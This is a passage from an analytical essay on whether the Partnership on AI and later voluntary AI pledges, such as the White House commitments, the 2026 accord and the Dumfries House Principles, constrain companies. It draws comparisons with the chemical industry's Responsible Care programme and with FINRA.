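On facial recognition, Lyons said that PAI decides case by case where it can have the most impact and is not always in the best position to take a stance. Instead, it tries to inform the debate and help members talk to one another. This policy is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why PAI was better placed to judge prison software than facial recognition, which its own members built and which it should, if anything, have known more about.

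Amazon and Microsoft did change their conduct on facial recognition. In June 2020, during mass protests in the United States, both announced temporary halts to sales of the technology to US police. The examples that VentureBeat reported from Lyons do not include these halts, and the timing suggests that the protests influenced the companies more than PAI did.

### What members said later

Access Now's departure does not seem to have started a wave of resignations. The Chinese technology company Baidu also left, leaving PAI without a Chinese presence, according to the newsletter item *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*. But the ACLU was still a partner in 2025, and PAI announced ten new partners that October. This is not strong evidence that nonprofits were satisfied, because they pay no dues and staying requires little of them.

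Leibowicz's study has the most detailed evidence on what later participants thought. It draws on interviews with 13 people from organisations that took part in two PAI projects, the deepfake competition and the Synthetic Media Framework, and with 10 government policymakers from North America and Europe. Claire Leibowicz, who had worked at PAI since its early days and led both projects, declared this interest and did the research for a doctorate at Oxford, without editorial oversight from PAI.

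The participants had chosen to work with PAI, so they were likely to think well of it, and some did. An interviewee from civil society said PAI was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy" but kept just enough distance, because it would lose its purpose if it did too much for industry.

An industry interviewee who had worked on voluntary commitments was much more negative, calling them "not effective at motivating action of any kind". The remark is about voluntary commitments in general, not PAI alone, but it is closer to Access Now's complaint than to Lyons's reply, and it comes from someone who worked for a company in the projects. The interviewee was also surprised by how hard it was to reach even minimal agreement within the industry.

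### Does membership help companies avoid regulation?

Critics call it ethics washing when a company uses ethical language to look responsible or to ward off binding law. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, a 2026 paper, describes ethics in such cases as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". If PAI not only failed to change companies but also helped them avoid laws that would have changed them, the public would be better off without it.

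Hagendorff calls PAI "exemplary" of ethics that calms public criticism while the criticised practices continue, and argues that companies can point to their membership whenever they need to head off serious regulation.

Ochigame describes three ways governments can treat a technology: leave it unregulated, require technical adjustments that barely affect profits, or restrict or ban it. Companies tend to accept the first two and oppose the third. Ochigame suggests that talk of fairness and bias helps them because it shifts the debate from whether the police should use facial recognition to whether it works equally well on everyone. The example given is Microsoft, which lobbied in Washington state for a law requiring measures such as bias tests while cities elsewhere were passing bans.

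Ben Green also uses PAI as an example in the journal special issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), writing that its civil society partners do not appear to have much influence. Green's evidence about PAI comes from Access Now's letter and Ochigame's article, so it should not count as a third, independent finding.

Good evidence for the charge would include a company citing PAI to argue against a bill, or a legislator weakening a bill because PAI seemed to be dealing with the problem. None of the three authors offers either. Hagendorff writes only that companies "can" use their membership in this way. Ochigame does not report that Microsoft mentioned PAI in Washington state.

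Internal discussions could also show that companies wanted PAI for this purpose, and Ochigame describes one from a January 2019 meeting. According to Ochigame, Ito and PAI's founding co-chair Mustafa Suleyman discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort. If the account is accurate, this is a striking admission from one of PAI's founders. But both men also said that their original intentions had been better, which suggests that PAI drifted into this role and that its founders did not design it as a shield. Suleyman did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

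Green adds evidence from the wider industry, citing an ethnographic study of Silicon Valley in which people at ethics events routinely described ethics as self-regulation that would stave off government rules. Green also recounts that Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on a European Union expert group, said industry representatives had removed the red lines he was asked to draft. Ochigame's story about S.B. 10 is weaker evidence because it involves PAI's staff and does not describe any company asking for a change.

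The best evidence is that PAI criticised risk tools, which its major companies did not sell, but took no position on facial recognition, which they did sell. That is what one would expect if PAI were protecting its members' sales. However, these are only two cases, and the second has another good explanation. Members disagreed so strongly about facial recognition that PAI might have stayed neutral even without corporate money.

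Ochigame's point about sales also weakens the charge. If the major companies had no risk tools to sell, they had little reason to prevent a law against such tools, so the S.B. 10 dispute is not evidence that PAI was protecting their products. Ochigame could reply that the companies cared about the precedent, because if courts treat bias as a technical fault, police can more easily do the same. That is plausible, but none of the emails Ochigame quotes shows that any company thought this way.

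Critics might answer that they should not have to produce conclusive proof. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that many of the techniques industries use to influence research and policy are subtle and break no rules. This is a fair reason not to clear PAI just because no incriminating email has surfaced, but it is not evidence against PAI. A theory that treats missing evidence as a sign of subtlety would be very hard to disprove.

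Defenders can also point out that PAI has sometimes asked for binding rules. Its 2019 report called on governments to reject secret risk tools and publish independent audits, and Partnership on AI (2020) presented the facial recognition paper as a way to help policymakers write comprehensive laws. Some of Leibowicz's interviewees saw voluntary guidance as a first step towards legislation, although many said it could not replace laws. The ACLU also campaigned for bans while it was a member of PAI.

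Published principles can also help a company's critics. In Computer Weekly's *AI experts question tech industry's ethical commitments*, researcher Alex Hanna said that Google's AI principles had not stopped it from taking a controversial contract with the Israeli government, but that workers who opposed the contract could use the principles to organise. The Tenets are less useful for this because they rule out so little.

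## What would make such a pledge bind, and do later ones?

A pledge restrains a company if breaking it would cost more than keeping it. Suppose a company has promised to test its models thoroughly, and doing so would delay its next release at a cost of $50 million (the numbers here are invented). If it skips the tests, there is a 10% chance that outsiders will find out, in which case it would lose $20 million in business. Skipping the tests therefore costs the company $2 million on average and saves it $50 million.

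In general, a company that cares only about money will keep its pledge when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that someone discovers a breach, *L* is the loss that follows, and *C* is the cost of keeping the pledge. Signing costs little whatever these numbers are. Better inspection may not be enough. In the example, the company would skip the tests even if discovery were certain, because it would lose only $20 million.

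According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's 2000 study of the US chemical industry, many economists expect that when a pledge has no penalties, bad performers will join to hide among good ones, and members will adopt the rules on paper without following them. Outsiders then find it harder to tell careful firms from careless ones, because they have all signed the same code. Other scholars think such a pledge can still work, because an industry body can embarrass laggards in front of their peers, change what managers value, and spread useful methods. In the terms of the example, embarrassment raises *L* and shared methods lower *C*.

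Doctors also work under broad ethical principles, with some success. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gives four reasons to expect less from principles in AI development:

- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI companies owe that duty mainly to their shareholders.
- Medicine has built up professional norms over centuries and revised them after scandals and atrocities. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable tradition.
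- Ethics committees, professional boards and hospital policies turn medical principles into daily practice. AI developers have no proven methods for this and must decide for themselves what a word like "fair" requires.
- Medicine has strong legal and professional accountability. A doctor can lose the licence to practise, while most software engineers never needed one.

Mittelstadt accepts that medical standards have not prevented all negligence. His 2019 paper predates the European Union's AI Act, so the legal gap has since narrowed. A bigger problem with the medical comparison is that medical ethics mainly governs individual professionals, while companies signed the Tenets. Chemical manufacturers are a closer match, since they compete for profit and can harm people who never bought anything from them.

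### The chemical industry's experience

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed during the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

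Responsible Care was therefore much more detailed than the Tenets, but its codes did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox used the emissions reports that US law requires from factories. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. From 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on this scale. The gap is small, about a twentieth of the typical spread between firms, but statistically significant (p < 0.01).

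A comparison with the years before the programme gives a similar result. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by only about 2. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join. This is consistent with some firms joining to avoid scrutiny, though the heavier polluters also had the most to learn.

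The study is stronger evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed them down. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the association could have pointed to a large improvement that its programme had not obviously caused.

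Responsible Care added outside inspection in 2005, when it began requiring members to obtain third-party certification, but two studies found that this had no statistically significant effect on emissions or accidents. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined accidents at 1,136 facilities.

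These results are discouraging, though they do not prove that certification had no effect. One possible explanation is the wording of the original codes. If a code requires a company to have a programme for reducing waste but sets no target level, an auditor can truthfully certify a plant whose emissions have not changed.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that one scholar credits with making US nuclear plants much safer. The institute twice gave the federal nuclear regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The institute also had fewer companies to watch, and regulation limited competition among them. AI companies compete fiercely, so *C* is probably higher for them.

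### Five questions for a pledge

The chemical and nuclear cases suggest five questions to ask about any voluntary pledge:

1. Is the duty specific?
2. Who checks whether members fulfil it?
3. Does anyone publish the results?
4. What does a breach cost?
5. Can a member leave freely?

Specific duties, outside checks and published results make a breach easier to detect, and penalties give companies more reason to avoid one. But a company that can leave whenever it likes can avoid the penalties by leaving, so a pledge could do well on the other four questions and still fail.

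The table applies the questions to the Tenets and four later efforts. The companies were still working on the planned standards body in September 2026, so its row assumes that the body will copy its model, the US regulator of brokers.

| Pledge | Specific duty? | Who checks? | Results published? | Cost of a breach | Free to leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAI's Tenets (2016) | No | Nobody | No | None that PAI publicises | Yes |
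| White House voluntary commitments (2023) | In part | Nobody officially | Reports on models, not on compliance | None | Yes |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Dated steps, but internal standards | An auditor the company hires, and a board committee | A roadmap, with no date for audit results | None set | Yes |
| Planned AI standards body, if it copies its model | Yes | The body's own examiners | Yes | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Only if the law does not require membership |
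| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | No | Nobody named | No arrangement announced | None | Yes |

#### The 2023 commitments

In 2023, 15 companies made eight commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Some of the commitments were fairly concrete, such as rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Others were as loose as the Tenets, such as a promise to "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done.

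Even the scope of the White House pledge was uncertain. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, so a company slightly behind its rivals could argue that its new model was exempt. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

#### The 2026 accord

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, including only two of PAI's founding companies, Google and Meta. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It initially had no deadlines.

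The companies and the government's AI task force added deadlines in December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

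Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date, which makes this commitment much more specific than anything in the Tenets. But as Stan notes, it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company also hires its own auditor, who will have some reason to please it. And if the standards are internal, a company could pass its audit by setting easy ones.

The White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But at the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

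#### The planned standards body and FINRA

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body, an idea from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the body's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers and investment firms.

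FINRA is a private nonprofit, but federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join it. Its examiners can demand a firm's records and question its staff, and FINRA can bar people from the industry for refusing to cooperate. If the examiners find a violation, FINRA's enforcement staff can bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine or suspend a firm or broker, bar the broker, or expel the firm. The firm or broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that supervises FINRA, and finally to a court. FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary records online.

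Expulsion from FINRA is a severe punishment because a firm generally must be a member to deal with the public. An AI body could have similar rules and examiners, but it would lack this threat unless the law required membership. If it expelled OpenAI without such a law, OpenAI could keep selling its models. The company would lose some reputation and perhaps some customers, but PAI could already impose that kind of penalty.

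#### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest pledge returns to the Tenets' approach. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that hosts policy discussions, published ten principles on 4 December. They call for AI that serves people and the environment, caution at the frontier, human accountability, and fair sharing of benefits and burdens. The foundation says in its announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), that the principles do not aim "to prescribe a regulatory system".

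It isn't clear who has made a promise. The foundation says people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies contributed to the principles, but LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites a BBC report that calls several of the companies signatories. A contributor can disown a text more easily than a signatory can. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) suggests that critics could at least quote the principles back at the companies later.

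### What the companies disclosed

Wang and colleagues tried to measure whether companies kept the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every item, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

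Google satisfied 76.7% of the items, Microsoft 73.3%, Amazon and Meta 66.7% each, and IBM 53.3%. The average for all 16 companies was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, and Apple, which PAI also counts as a founding member, did worst with 13.3%.

PAI's founding companies therefore did reasonably well, but there were large gaps. Eleven companies, including Meta and IBM, scored zero on protecting model weights. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief could use them to run a copy. Only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority.

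The scores measure published evidence, which may differ from conduct. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't publicize it gets no credit, even though it may have a good security reason for staying quiet. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically passed the items on marking such content. Meta earned a point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study cannot show which practices the companies would have adopted anyway.

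Another measure suggests that companies can easily withdraw voluntary disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades developers on what they reveal about how they build their models, what the models can do, and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Meta's score halved between 2024 and 2025. IBM was among the more transparent companies, while Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic finished in the middle. The researchers suggest that these last five want to avoid a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one, so embarrassment seems to work on them up to a point.

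Neither the study nor the index tests the Tenets, because neither uses them as a standard or compares companies before and after they joined PAI. IBM belonged to PAI throughout and did much better on the index than in the study, while Meta, another founder, became much less transparent. It would be hard to attribute either the good or the bad results to the Tenets.

### Google's promise on weapons

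A specific promise can also fail if the company that made it can delete it. In June 2018, after employees protested against its work on software for analysing military drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It set much clearer limits than the Tenets' clause on "opposing" AI that violates human rights.

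Google's AI principles may have cost it money. In October 2018 the company dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and that it lacked some of the government certifications it needed.

Google removed the list in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. The revised principles still mentioned international law and human rights but no longer ruled out weapons.

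Google needed no one's permission to remove its promise and faced no penalty. The promise was still more useful than a vague one, because journalists could compare the two versions and report exactly what Google had removed. The Tenets' human rights clause is vague enough that a company could change its mind about it without editing the text.

### The case for soft pledges

Soft pledges do have advantages. Companies can agree on one in a few months, while a law may take years. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and follow a similar approach in countries with different laws. Rivals who meet to discuss a pledge can learn from one another. Auditors or legislators may later build on the wording. A trade association may have no stronger option, since antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

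Responsible Care is a good test of this defence because it began with loose requirements and later tightened them. Its best result came before it introduced outside certification. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method gave an effect less than a quarter as large, but even that implied savings of $180 million a year.

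A pledge without sanctions can reduce accidents without speeding up cuts in emissions, probably because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A company that learns how to prevent accidents has good reason to use that knowledge even without a penalty. If so, soft pledges can help AI companies with failures that hurt the companies themselves, such as an unreliable product that drives customers away, but will do less about harms to outsiders.

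The programme also helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. Bringing rivals together benefited the companies, but a better reputation could also have reduced the pressure on them to pollute less.

The codes did lead to stronger measures. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King recounts that the industry first resisted his research with Lenox, but then changed the programme's leadership, added outside verification and set up a system for disciplining members. King thought the changes were helping, though the later studies of certification found no clear improvement in emissions or accidents. The original codes had been quick to adopt, but certification became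 mandatory only about 15 years later.

King and Lenox could show the programme's weakness only because US law required chemical plants to report their emissions, whether or not they had joined it. They warned that a study like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many industries. The Tenets do not require members to publish comparable data about their AI systems.
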